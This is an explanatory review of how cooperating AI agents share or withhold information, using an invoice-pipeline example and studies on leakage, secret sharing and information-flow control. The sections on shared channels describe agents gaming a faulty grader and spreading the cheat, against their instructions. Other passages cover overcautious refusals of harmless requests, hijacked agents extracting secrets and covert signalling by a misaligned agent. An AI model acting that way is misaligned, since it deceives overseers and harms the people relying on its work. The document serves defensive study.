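Telling agents to be open was much less effective. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues used to compare prompts, an instruction to share all information raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 23% to only 46.7%. Longer discussions did not solve the problem either, and larger groups did worse. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. *Consilience* (2026) also concludes that adding agents or rounds does not guarantee better reasoning.

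These figures describe models from 2025, and newer ones may pool facts better. Of the generated tasks, Li and colleagues kept only those that agents could rarely solve without pooling facts, so HiddenBench measures how much silence hurts performance when decisive facts are scattered, not how often they are scattered at work. Decisive facts are probably scattered fairly often in the invoice pipeline, since recognising a duplicate bill takes both the delivery records and the payment history.

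A more limited exchange recovered much of the loss. Li and colleagues devised a short protocol in which each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong, over two rounds, before a final vote. GPT-4.1 reached 80% with this protocol, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 73%. This is far less than full disclosure, as supporters of restriction can reasonably point out, but the agents had to offer facts without knowing who needed them, which a strict need-to-know rule would not have allowed.

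### The cost of suspicion

A cautious agent may also become less willing to do what its peers ask. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents had begun their normal work, the researchers sent one of them an instruction designed to cause an explosion and watched whether it spread between agents until one carried it out.

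They tested two kinds of defence on five OpenAI models: a safety instruction in each agent's standing orders, and a "vaccine", which was a false memory of having received a malicious request and handled it safely. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the request spreading. In a separate experiment, they gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many the agents carried out.

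| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions prevented explosions in about a tenth of the runs, but they cut acceptance of harmless requests by 26 to 35 percentage points. One version of GPT-4o went from accepting 92% of the requests to 17%. The vaccines improved safety without measurably reducing cooperation, so the "tax" in the title is avoidable, at least by this measure.

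The active vaccine had the best average, and it works partly by getting agents to warn one another. This supports openness about suspicions, but only mildly, because the active instruction did barely better than the passive one.

The experiment does not measure how much is lost when agents share information only on a need-to-know basis. Peigné and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean carrying out odd requests, which has more to do with credulity than disclosure, and they acknowledge that it is an imperfect proxy for working well together. They tested models from 2023 and 2024 against simple attacks. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses "multi-agent security tax" more broadly, for any trade-off between controls on agents and their performance, and still lists secure coordination without a loss of collaboration as an open problem.

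### Shared channels when some agents cheat

In a 2026 Google DeepMind study, open channels helped both sides at once. Paglieri and colleagues had 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, try to prove 71 mathematical conjectures and forbade them to cheat. The agents had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library, according to Clark in *Import AI 472*. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library.

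In the first hour the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one found a flaw in the grader that let false proofs pass, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that agents searching the library for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs, worked out the method and noted it for their own use. Agents later spread it further through private messages.

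Nine per cent of the agents used the cheat without hesitation, and another 5% held out at first and then gave in. Some of those that gave in had seen false proofs go unpunished and decided the ban would not be enforced. They were also losing, because each problem closed as soon as any agent submitted an accepted proof. Another 24% refused to cheat and objected. The remaining 62% never noticed, although the evidence was in a library open to all of them.

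The objectors used the same channels as the cheats. One audited the library, realised what had happened and messaged three peers. Another confirmed the flaw, declined to use it and posted a public warning. Others boycotted the work or proposed repairs to the grader. The objectors failed to stop the cheating because they couldn't remove a false proof, formally dispute one or penalise its author, and nobody was monitoring the feedback line where they sent their complaints.

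The Next Web concludes that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. It is right about the audit, but the library clearly did much to spread the cheat. The agent that found the flaw didn't need the library to cheat, but many of those that followed did. The evidence comes from one group of agents on one set of problems, so it can't show how much cheating there would have been without the library.

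In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this directly in 17 experiments. Agents received programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a colleague's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats but leaving them visible gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them also cheated. Results also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

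Shared warnings helped a lot if they came early. In teams where the record showed one cheat and did not say whether the system had accepted it, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning in the team chat and 2 after two. But in another experiment, when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. This may explain why the objectors in the DeepMind study had so little effect, since the grader had accepted the false proofs before anyone complained. Where the warning appeared also mattered, since a note in the record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference.

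Honest agents that keep their suspicions to themselves can leave their colleagues worse off. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, cheating was at 30% after three rounds when the honest agents kept quiet, but 12% when they issued warnings. However, neither Vaid nor Paglieri and colleagues included an outside attacker who could read the warnings and adapt. Agents can also use shared channels to plan harm together, as in some of the 2026 incidents that Anderson reviews in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

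A warning also does little good if nobody believes it. In the game studied in *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room is deadly and the others don't. When the informed agent was honest, 44% of the agents that voiced doubts about its warnings entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those that didn't. The gap also appeared among agents running on the same model. Those running on Grok 4.6 entered the room 92% of the time when they voiced doubts and 39% when they didn't. Teaching agents to distrust their peers could lead them to ignore honest warnings.

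Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents have a way to get a wrong acceptance reversed. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. With hidden tests, even a team that shares all its work would keep one secret from its members. Like Kerckhoffs's key, the tests can be replaced by the company if they leak.

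## The case for deciding by recipient

People who take a middle view think that what an agent should tell a peer depends on which peer is asking and why, while supporters of restriction and openness mostly argue about how much to tell. The payment agent can't pay a supplier without the supplier's bank details, but the mail agent rarely needs them. Marking the details "confidential" doesn't settle whether the ledger agent should share them, because that depends on the recipient.

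### Contextual integrity

This view draws on a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) uses the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where people have little to hide from passers-by. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy. Tenants who tell a landlord about their finances lose no privacy, because landlords normally ask. But people may rightly be angry if a friend reveals details of their troubled marriage.

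Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by five things: who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms for sharing it. Suppose the ledger agent sends a supplier's bank details to the payment agent. The subject is the supplier, the type is bank details, and the terms are that the payment agent uses them only to pay an approved invoice. Changing any of the five can make the flow improper. In an example from *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), an agent with legitimate access to a customer's postal address may share it to arrange a delivery, but not in a request for product support.

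Need-to-know also depends on the recipient's task, but its default is to withhold, whereas Nissenbaum rejects any presumption against sharing. In the HiddenBench emergency, for example, contextual integrity would have allowed the agent that knew about the supply truck to mention it, since no norm forbids telling colleagues who are planning the same evacuation. *The Claws in Plain Sight* has since largely brought need-to-know back by accepting a disclosure only if it is also necessary for the user's task.

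The theory relies on norms that people already share, such as those between doctors and patients. A mail agent and a ledger agent have no such shared norms, so someone has to write norms for them. Letting agents learn norms from one another is risky because one careless agent could lower the standards of a whole team. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents that saw their peers disclose sensitive details became more likely to treat such details as shareable.

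### How much detail a message can carry

Economists have a different reason to expect agents to tell some recipients less than others. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), an adviser knows something that a decision-maker doesn't, and the two want slightly different decisions. An MIT OpenCourseWare economics lecture works through a simple version of this model.

The adviser knows a number t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision-maker hears the adviser's message and picks a number y. The decision-maker wants y to equal t, but the adviser wants it to equal t + b, where b is the adviser's bias. Both know b, and the adviser can lie without penalty.

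If the decision-maker believed exact reports, the adviser would report t + b instead of t. The decision-maker can foresee this, so exact reports are not credible, but a vaguer message can be. Suppose the adviser says only whether t is below or above some threshold c. The decision-maker then picks the middle of the range, which is c/2 for "low" and (1 + c)/2 for "high". The adviser has no reason to lie as long as it would be equally happy with either decision when t is exactly c. This requires the adviser's ideal decision, c + b, to lie halfway between the two:

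c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

c = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the threshold is 0.3, and the decision-maker picks 0.15 or 0.65. With a smaller bias, the adviser can credibly use more ranges, such as three if the bias is below 1/12. Once the bias reaches 1/4, the lower range disappears and the adviser can't convey anything. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under much more general assumptions, the adviser's messages still report only the range in which the truth lies. With some further assumptions, they also showed that the decision-maker does better when the two parties' preferences are closer.

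The adviser's messages are vague because it would lie when lying served its goals, and the decision-maker knows this. An agent that never lies can give exact figures and be believed, even by peers whose goals differ from its own, provided they know it is honest. The model therefore doesn't show that an honest agent should be vague with such peers. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) adds a cost of lying to the model and finds that the adviser comes close to full truthfulness as this cost grows very large.

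In Kartik's model, advisers exaggerate even though lying has drawbacks for them, and their listeners discount what they hear. If an adviser told the truth, listeners would therefore infer a number lower than the real one. An honest agent among exaggerators could have the same problem.

The model does show that a vague message can be both honest and useful. The MIT lecturer points out that an adviser who truthfully reports only that t is above the threshold isn't lying. The ledger agent could likewise tell the mail agent that an invoice is too high without saying by how much. The model also gives listeners a reason to be cautious. The mail agent says it needs "full context", but it could make that claim whether or not it was true, so the claim is weak evidence if the mail agent might have other aims.

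Crawford and Sobel's result is less useful to the ledger agent for judging leaks. In their model, the adviser and decision-maker both want a higher action y when the adviser's private information t is higher, and both know how much their preferences differ. The ledger agent doesn't know whether an attacker controls the mail agent, and if one does, the two agents have almost no shared interest.

### Where information goes when teams grow

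Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, measured how far information spreads when agents take little account of who should receive it. They took 485 scenarios from the AgentLeak test suite, covering corporate, financial, medical and legal work, and tracked one protected item in each, such as a diagnosis or an account number. They ran every scenario with the original two agents and in five larger layouts of up to ten agents.

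The share of scenarios with a leak somewhere in the system stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. But the information reached more agents, even with no attacker making them spread it. Without an attacker, the protected item reached at least one of the added agents in 35.3% of scenarios when a coordinator directed six workers, in about 45% with peer-to-peer teams, and in 49.9% with a seven-agent hierarchy. Adding an adversary that targeted internal channels raised the hierarchy's figure to 52.2%.

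Ogundoyin and Ikram describe this as a rise from 0% to 52.2%, but the zero is true by definition, because the two-agent layout has no added agents. They also treated every added agent as unauthorised. A company that added a third agent would presumably give it permission to see some information, so some of these disclosures would be legitimate in practice.

The rates also depended heavily on the model. In the larger layouts, GPT-5-mini passed the item to an added agent in 57 to 66% of scenarios, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in only 9 to 12%. Gemini rarely forwarded identifiers such as phone numbers, but forwarded confidential strategies 27.6% of the time and criminal histories 63.6%.

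The software that connects the agents mattered too. With the same model and hierarchy, the rate was 49.9% in LangGraph and 24.7% in AutoGen. When the item could reach any added agent only through an intermediary, it did so 60.3% of the time in LangGraph and 2.8% of the time in AutoGen. Ogundoyin and Ikram suggest this is because LangGraph keeps a shared record that later agents can read, whereas AutoGen's agents have to repeat the information in each message.

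When one agent asked another to confirm or deny a specific protected value, the reply disclosed it 25.9% of the time, compared with less than 3% for every other kind of exchange. So it may not be safe for the ledger agent to check a bank account for the mail agent by answering yes or no, because a "yes" would confirm an attacker's guess.

### Detect, decide, transform

Ogundoyin and Ikram's remedy is RECONS, a program that intercepts what agents send and edits it according to who will receive it. It works in three steps:

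1. **Detect.** RECONS looks for protected information. It uses pattern matching for things like account numbers, a small model that recognises names and similar items, and a larger language model for information that has no fixed form, such as a pending lawsuit.
2. **Decide.** It checks whether the recipient may have each item. If so, the item goes through unchanged.
3. **Transform.** It alters anything the recipient may not have. It encrypts identifiers into strings of the same format, which someone with the key can reverse, and replaces names with pseudonyms. It rewrites sensitive prose in vaguer terms and deletes it if the rewriting fails.

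The second step needs a known recipient, which RECONS has only for messages between agents and reads from shared memory. For logs, tool inputs and other channels, it instead uses one list of permitted fields for all recipients.

Ogundoyin and Ikram tested RECONS on 405 scenarios that they had not used to develop it. They compared it with blanket redaction, which deletes every protected item it detects, and with Presidio, an open-source tool. Neither of these takes the recipient into account.

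| Method | Protected items that still got through | Permitted items that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 96.7% | – |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS blocked almost as many protected items as blanket redaction and preserved far more of what agents were entitled to receive. But the figures for permitted items rest on only 303 cases, all from 10 of the 405 scenarios. A fixed list of permitted fields, applied to every recipient alike, did about as well as RECONS, letting through 29.81% of protected items and preserving all the permitted ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence against deleting everything sensitive, but weak evidence that checking the recipient adds much. It could hardly have shown more with permitted items in so few scenarios.

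RECONS had failed to detect 95.5% of the protected items it let through. It missed information in ordinary prose most often, and it let through 55.7% of items whose sensitivity depended on their meaning, compared with 23.3% of identifiers. A better rule about who may know what would not have caught the undetected items, because RECONS would never have applied it to them.

### One supplier, two recipients

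Suppose the payment agent and the mail agent in the invoice pipeline both ask the ledger agent about the same supplier. The ledger agent drafts the same reply to both, with the unpaid invoices, the bank account, the name of the supplier's accounts clerk, and a note that the company may drop the supplier after a dispute.

If detection works, RECONS finds the bank account by its pattern, the clerk's name with the small model, and the note with the language model. The company has decided that both agents may see the invoices, only the payment agent may see the bank account, only the mail agent may see the clerk's name, and neither may see the note. The two agents then receive different versions:

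| Item | Payment agent receives | Mail agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid invoices | The full list | The full list |
| Bank account | The real number | An encrypted number in the same format |
| Accounts clerk | A pseudonym | The real name |
| Note about the dispute | A vaguer statement, or nothing | A vaguer statement, or nothing |

Neither agent has a higher clearance than the other, because each receives something the other doesn't. The note is the item most likely to reach the wrong agent, because it is ordinary prose and the language model may not classify it as sensitive.

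The encrypted bank account looks real, so the mail agent may notice that it differs from the account on a genuine invoice and accuse the supplier of fraud. If the ledger agent knows about the substitution and says nothing, it also lets the mail agent believe something false. A visible gap or a label such as "encrypted" would avoid both problems, but a hijacked mail agent would then know that the company is withholding something.

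### Harmless pieces that add up

The main objection to deciding item by item is that several answers, each harmless alone, can together reveal a secret. Nissenbaum herself asks whether norms that govern simple data are enough to protect what someone can infer from it. A hijacked mail agent that splits its questions between the ledger agent and the matching agent could work out which invoices the company is about to pay.

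Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, describe compositional privacy leakage, in which an attacker combines answers from several agents to learn something none of them revealed alone. In one of their examples, one agent can match customer numbers to names, a second knows what each customer bought, and a third holds insurance claims. An attacker that questions all three learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has been buying equipment to monitor his heart.

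They built 119 scenarios, pairing requests that would expose a secret with legitimate requests that also required combining several agents' answers. The defending agents could answer or refuse. The researchers tried several defences:

- In the simplest, each agent reasoned step by step about whether to answer.
- In another, it also had a list of dangerous combinations and a record of the questions it had already received.
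- A "theory of mind" defence added an estimate of what the questioner knew and wanted.
- In self-voting, one agent considered the request several times and refused if any attempt came out against answering.
- In group voting, the agents pooled their records of questions and answers, and any one of them could block a reply.

The table gives the share of attacks that failed, followed by the share of legitimate requests that succeeded.

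| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| With list and record | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Self-voting | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Group voting | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

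Group voting stopped most attacks without reducing the success of legitimate requests. Having the models think about the questioner's motives stopped slightly more, but made two of the three refuse too often. The list and the record alone worked nearly as well for GPT-5 but barely helped the other two. All three models date from 2025, and more capable ones may need less elaborate defences.

Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for extracting each secret, so their results are closer to a worst case than to ordinary use. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same problem in ordinary work, checking 179,098 cases where someone might have reconstructed a protected item from messages that didn't state it. They confirmed no reconstructions. Agents doing their jobs seem unlikely to piece a secret together by accident, but an attacker that knows what to ask for can often do it deliberately.

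Group voting would let the ledger agent find out what the mail agent has been asking the matching agent, which it couldn't do on its own. But voting requires the agents to tell one another a great deal. Patil and colleagues kept the attacker out of the vote, but if the hijacked mail agent were one of the voters, it could read the pooled answers and block any reply it liked.

In *Judging Before Propagation*, Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026) instead check each item against what the recipient has already received and where the item will go next. They tested this on 144 cases, each with four working agents. Checking only the recipient's history reduced improper disclosures from an average of 15.84 per case to 10.47. Also checking the planned route reduced the average to 1.49 when the system removed items partway along, and to 0.62 when it withheld an item from the start if any later recipient shouldn't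 have it. The share of questions that the agents answered correctly fell from 81% to 80% with removal partway and 78% with withholding from the start. When a weaker model made the privacy judgements, those shares were 68% and 62%.

Wu and colleagues follow only the planned route, rather than every possible one. This matters because when Ogundoyin and Ikram tried blocking any item that could eventually reach an unauthorised agent, the rule would have stopped 14 of 17 permitted disclosures in a development test. Following the plan avoids most of this overblocking, but Wu and colleagues assume that the plan stays fixed while the agents work, and general-purpose agents often change their plans.

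### When the authorised recipient is compromised

A rule about who may receive what also fails if the attacker controls an agent that is allowed to receive the information. RECONS would send the real bank account to the payment agent even if someone had hijacked that agent. Wu and colleagues included compromised agents in their tests, and reduced the number of items that these agents saw but had no right to see from 2.90 per case to 0.35 or 0.16. But they explicitly do not aim to keep information from a compromised agent whose access is justified. *Loyal Agents* (2026) similarly argues that the norms of contextual integrity do not account for a recipient that is deliberately looking for information to exploit.

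Supporters can reply that deciding by recipient still limits the damage to what each job requires. They can also combine it with the threshold for disclosure, p < B / (B + L), by estimating the benefit and the risk separately for each peer. In the earlier example, a possible loss of 500 put the mail agent's threshold for the bank account at 0.2%. The payment agent can't do its job without the account. If the gain from telling it is 100 and the possible loss is the same, its threshold is about 17%. If the risk is 2% for both agents, the ledger agent should tell the payment agent but not the mail agent.

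The mail agent is probably also at greater risk of compromise, because it reads text from strangers all day, while the payment agent mostly reads messages from colleagues. The ledger agent can take this into account without judging how either agent behaves, which it may not be able to do reliably. But it shouldn't assume that the payment agent is safe, because a hijacked mail agent can pass malicious instructions to its peers.

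The ledger agent could reduce the loss further by sending the payment agent one bank account for each approved invoice instead of the complete list. An attacker who took over the payment agent would then get only the accounts of the suppliers it was paying that day.

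## The case for rules enforced outside the agent

The ledger agent can have a good rule about who should see a bank account and still send the account to the wrong agent. Some engineers therefore want ordinary software to control what agents can send, whom they can reach, and how many must agree before they act. The agents still use their judgement within these limits, but one agent's lapse should not be enough to cause a leak or a false payment.

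### Knowing a secret and keeping it

Models are much better at recognising private information than at protecting it. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 493 tasks that involved private information. In one, a therapist asks for an email to a colleague about new treatment methods, and the notes that the agent searches describe a client's therapy. When asked directly, the model classified the private details as sensitive 98% of the time. When it carried out the tasks, it leaked private details in 33% of them, although it had been instructed to respect privacy. In those cases, its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy and focused on completing the task.

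Wang and colleagues then made the model describe each flow of information by the five features that contextual integrity considers, and judge that flow before acting. This checklist, called PrivacyChecker, reduced GPT-4o's leak rate to 8.3%. The model's helpfulness fell slightly, from 2.69 to 2.45 on a 0-to-3 scale.

PrivacyChecker still relies on the model to decide what to share. With DeepSeek-R1, 36 leaks remained. The model had misjudged the information in 18 of them, and in 11 it had judged correctly and leaked anyway. In a further test, the researchers told GPT-4o which information was sensitive and ordered it not to share it, but it still leaked in 4.3% of cases. This is perhaps the best evidence for outside enforcement, because the model didn't have to judge what was sensitive.

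The researchers also ran PrivacyChecker as a separate tool and instructed the agent to get its approval before sending each email. In tests with working email and note-taking tools, this reduced the leak rate of OpenAI's o3 model from 26.3% to 5.3%. But nothing outside the agent enforced the instruction. Supporters of outside rules would have the mail server refuse any email that lacked approval. *PiSAs* (2026) partly does this by applying PrivacyChecker to each agent's message before the system transmits it, though a model still makes the judgement.

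These leak rates come from models released in 2024 and 2025, but the problem has not disappeared. *AgentCIScope* (2026) demonstrates a privacy violation by an agent running on GPT-6 Astra after a human-resources employee asked it to send an update about a job candidate. A single demonstration can't show how often such failures now happen.

### Outvoting a liar

Computer scientists have long designed systems that work even when some of their parts send false information. The classic paper, *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), describes generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors.

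Supporters of openness point out that two agents can expose a lying mail agent by comparing what it told them. But the comparison shows only that somebody lied. Suppose the mail agent has to tell the ledger agent and the matching agent whether a supplier has confirmed an invoice. Honest recipients should settle on the same answer, and if the mail agent is honest, it should be the answer that the mail agent sent. Consider two situations:

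- The mail agent is honest and tells both recipients "confirmed". The matching agent is compromised, and tells the ledger agent that it heard "disputed".
- The mail agent is compromised. It tells the ledger agent "confirmed" and the matching agent "disputed". The matching agent honestly passes on what it heard.

The ledger agent receives the same two messages whether the mail agent or the matching agent is lying. It must accept "confirmed" when the mail agent is honest, and since it can't tell the two cases apart, it must accept "confirmed" in both. By the same reasoning, the matching agent must accept "disputed" whenever the mail agent sends it that answer. So if the mail agent is lying, the two honest agents end up with different answers.

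Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. The mail agent sends its answer to three recipients, who tell one another what they heard and accept the majority answer. If one recipient lies, each honest recipient has two true reports and one false one. If the mail agent lies, the three honest recipients all have the same three reports, so they reach the same conclusion.

In general, a group of n agents can withstand f liars only if

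n ≥ 3f + 1

A group needs at least four agents to withstand one liar and seven to withstand two. To prove the bound for larger groups, Lamport and colleagues let each of three parties act for up to a third of the group. If a group of 3f agents could withstand f liars, three parties could withstand one, which is impossible.

Their solution assumes that messages arrive intact, that recipients know who sent them, and that recipients notice when an expected message is missing. Each agent must also be able to message every other agent directly. The number of messages grows quickly, from 9 for four agents, one of them a liar, to 156 for seven agents, two of them liars.

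Unforgeable signatures remove the need for a two-thirds honest majority. Three agents can then withstand one liar, because a compromised matching agent can't forge the mail agent's signature on a "disputed" message. If the mail agent signs two contradictory messages, the recipients have proof that it lied.

The agents can still agree on a false answer, because a hijacked mail agent can send the same lie to all the others. Lamport and colleagues recommend using several separate sources for important inputs, so the company might also check an invoice by calling the supplier.

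### Every copy is another reader

Engineers use the same mathematics to protect a calculation. They run several copies of a component, called replicas, and accept the answer most give. If the company ran four copies of the ledger agent, one compromised copy could not change what the company pays. But each copy needs the full accounts to do its work, so the compromised copy could still read every supplier's bank details.

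Engineers call this approach Byzantine fault tolerance. It protects integrity but not confidentiality, which it usually makes worse. The table assumes that each copy independently has a 2% chance of being compromised.

| Copies of the ledger agent | Compromised copies the group can withstand | Chance that there are more than that | Chance that an attacker can read the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
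| 1 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.23% | 7.8% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.03% | 13.2% |

Using four copies instead of one makes a false result less than one-eighth as likely, but a leak almost four times as likely. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which failure the company fears more. The extra copies are probably worthwhile for a payment decision, which a customer will see anyway, but probably not for a list of passwords.

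In 2003 Yin and colleagues published a design that reduces the conflict by separating agreement from execution. One group of machines agrees on the order of requests without being able to read them, and a smaller group that holds the data carries them out. Filters between the smaller group and the outside world pass on only replies that enough of its machines agree on. A single compromised machine in that group can read the data but can't send it out, which is a form of confinement.

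The design would be harder to use with language models. Two honest copies of the ledger agent will often word the same answer differently, so a filter can't rely on checking that their replies match. That check would work if the company limited replies to a fixed form, such as a total or a yes-or-no answer. The limit would also leave a compromised copy little room to hide information in its wording.

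### Splitting a secret

A company can spread a secret among several holders without letting any one of them read it. A single copy of a key is easy to lose, but extra copies make the key easier to steal. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) solves this problem by dividing the secret into n shares, so that any k of them recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is the number 42, and the company wants four agents to hold shares so that any two can recover it. The company picks a random number, say 20, and draws the line

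y = 42 + 20x

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, and each agent's share is the height at its own value of x. The arithmetic wraps round at a prime number, here 97, as hours do on a clock.

| Holder | Height of the line | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 + 20 = 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 42 + 40 = 82 | 82 |
| 3 | 42 + 60 = 102 | 5 |
| 4 | 42 + 80 = 122 | 25 |

Any two points determine a line. Holders 1 and 2 can together see that the line rises by 20 at each step, so they subtract 20 from 62 and get the secret, 42. An attacker who takes over just holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 62 at x = 1. Each possible secret from 0 to 96 fits exactly one such line, and all of these lines are equally likely, so the attacker learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have.

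A compromised holder can still do harm by submitting a false share. If holder 1 submits 70 instead of 62, combining it with holder 2's share of 82 gives a secret of 58, and nothing looks wrong. If holder 3 joins in, the three possible pairs give 58, 54 and 42, so the honest holders know that somebody lied but not who. With all four shares, they can identify the liar if there is only one, because the shares of holders 2, 3 and 4 lie on a line that gives 42, and no other three shares lie on a line.

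How the holders combine their shares also matters. If holder 2 sends its share directly to holder 1, holder 1 can combine it with its own real share and learn that the secret is 42, while giving holder 2 a false share that produces 58. In Shamir's example of a company that signs cheques, a device prevents this. Executives insert cards that carry their shares, and the device reconstructs the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. A payment system could do the same with shares from the ledger agent and the matching agent. Neither agent would see the key, and one compromised agent couldn't sign a payment alone.

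Suppose a secret is split among four holders so that any two shares recover it. If each holder has an independent 2% risk of compromise, an attacker has a 0.23% chance of getting two shares, compared with a 7.8% chance of getting the secret if all four hold complete copies. However, two holders must be available and honest whenever anyone needs the secret.

Secret sharing suits passwords and keys because agents need to use them without reading them. It suits the accounts themselves much less, because the ledger agent can't look for a duplicate bill in shares that look like random numbers. In practice, somebody has to reassemble the data first.

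### Labels that travel with the data

When agents do have to read data, software can track where it came from and where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FIDES that attaches two labels to each piece of data. One lists who may read it, and the other records whether its source is trusted. When an agent combines several pieces, only readers allowed to see all of them may see the result, and the result is labeled untrusted if any piece is.

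The software checks these labels whenever the agent tries to use a tool. It allows consequential actions, such as payments, only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision. It allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read all the information that went into it. A hidden instruction might lead the model to attempt a forbidden action, but the software will still block it.

In the invoice pipeline, suppose that only the ledger agent, the payment agent and the finance team may read bank accounts, while all the agents may read unpaid invoices. If the ledger agent reads both and then writes to the mail agent, the software blocks the message, even if it mentions only the invoices. This is because the software has no way to determine which of the things the agent read affected the message.

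FIDES reduces this overblocking by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns restricted data, the software stores it and shows the model only a placeholder, which the model can pass to another tool without seeing the contents. If the model needs information from the contents, it can query a separate model that has no tools. The system can also restrict the answer to a few options. For example, if the query is whether an email contains a meeting request, a yes-or-no answer can't carry an attacker's instructions.

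Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a suite of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with attacks hidden in the data. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, 21 times against FIDES with its checks switched off, and never against FIDES with the checks on. The table shows the share of tasks each version completed when there were no attacks.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
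|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Hiding data recovers part of the loss in three of the four settings, but FIDES completes only about half of the banking tasks that an ordinary agent can do. Some of the loss occurs because the model struggles with placeholders, and a better model reduces it. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and current models may well do better.

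Better models won't remove the remaining limits on what the agent can do, because the policy imposes them by design. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which an attacker would exploit. The invoice pipeline has the same problem, since its purpose is to pay money in response to outside documents. With checks like these, a person or a fixed procedure would have to approve paying an invoice.

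FIDES's guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so an observer can still learn something from the agent's choices. If the ledger agent sends a reminder only when a balance exceeds some amount, the reminder reveals that the balance is high. Costa and colleagues considered blocking such signals, but this would essentially stop an agent from writing to anything public after reading anything confidential.

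They also assume that the model is trustworthy and that attacks come from the data. A misaligned agent could deliberately signal through the order of its actions, so labels probably protect better against hijacking than against an agent with its own aims.

### Fewer connections

A simpler rule limits which agents can message each other. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a test called MAMA to measure how much this helps. They gave one agent in a group of four to six a document containing private details. Another agent tried to collect those details by presenting its questions as necessary for the shared task, much as the hijacked mail agent asks for "full context". The agents exchanged messages for up to ten rounds, and the researchers counted how many private details the attacker recovered.

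With six agents running on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, the attacker recovered 25.3% of the details when every agent could message every other, and 13.0% when the agents formed a chain. Distance from the target made a bigger difference. When the target was at one end of the chain, the attacker recovered 21.8% from the next position, 13.5% from two steps away, 6.4% from three and 1.3% from the far end. Most leaks happened in the first two or three rounds. Dates and places leaked most easily, while official identification numbers hardly leaked.

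These results suggest that the company shouldn't let the mail agent write to the ledger agent directly. But removing connections may not be enough, because the choice of model mattered more than the layout. GPT-4o leaked only 4.5% in the fully connected group of six, much less than Llama did in a chain. Ogundoyin and Ikram also found that, with the same layout, leakage could vary 150-fold depending on the software that connected the agents.

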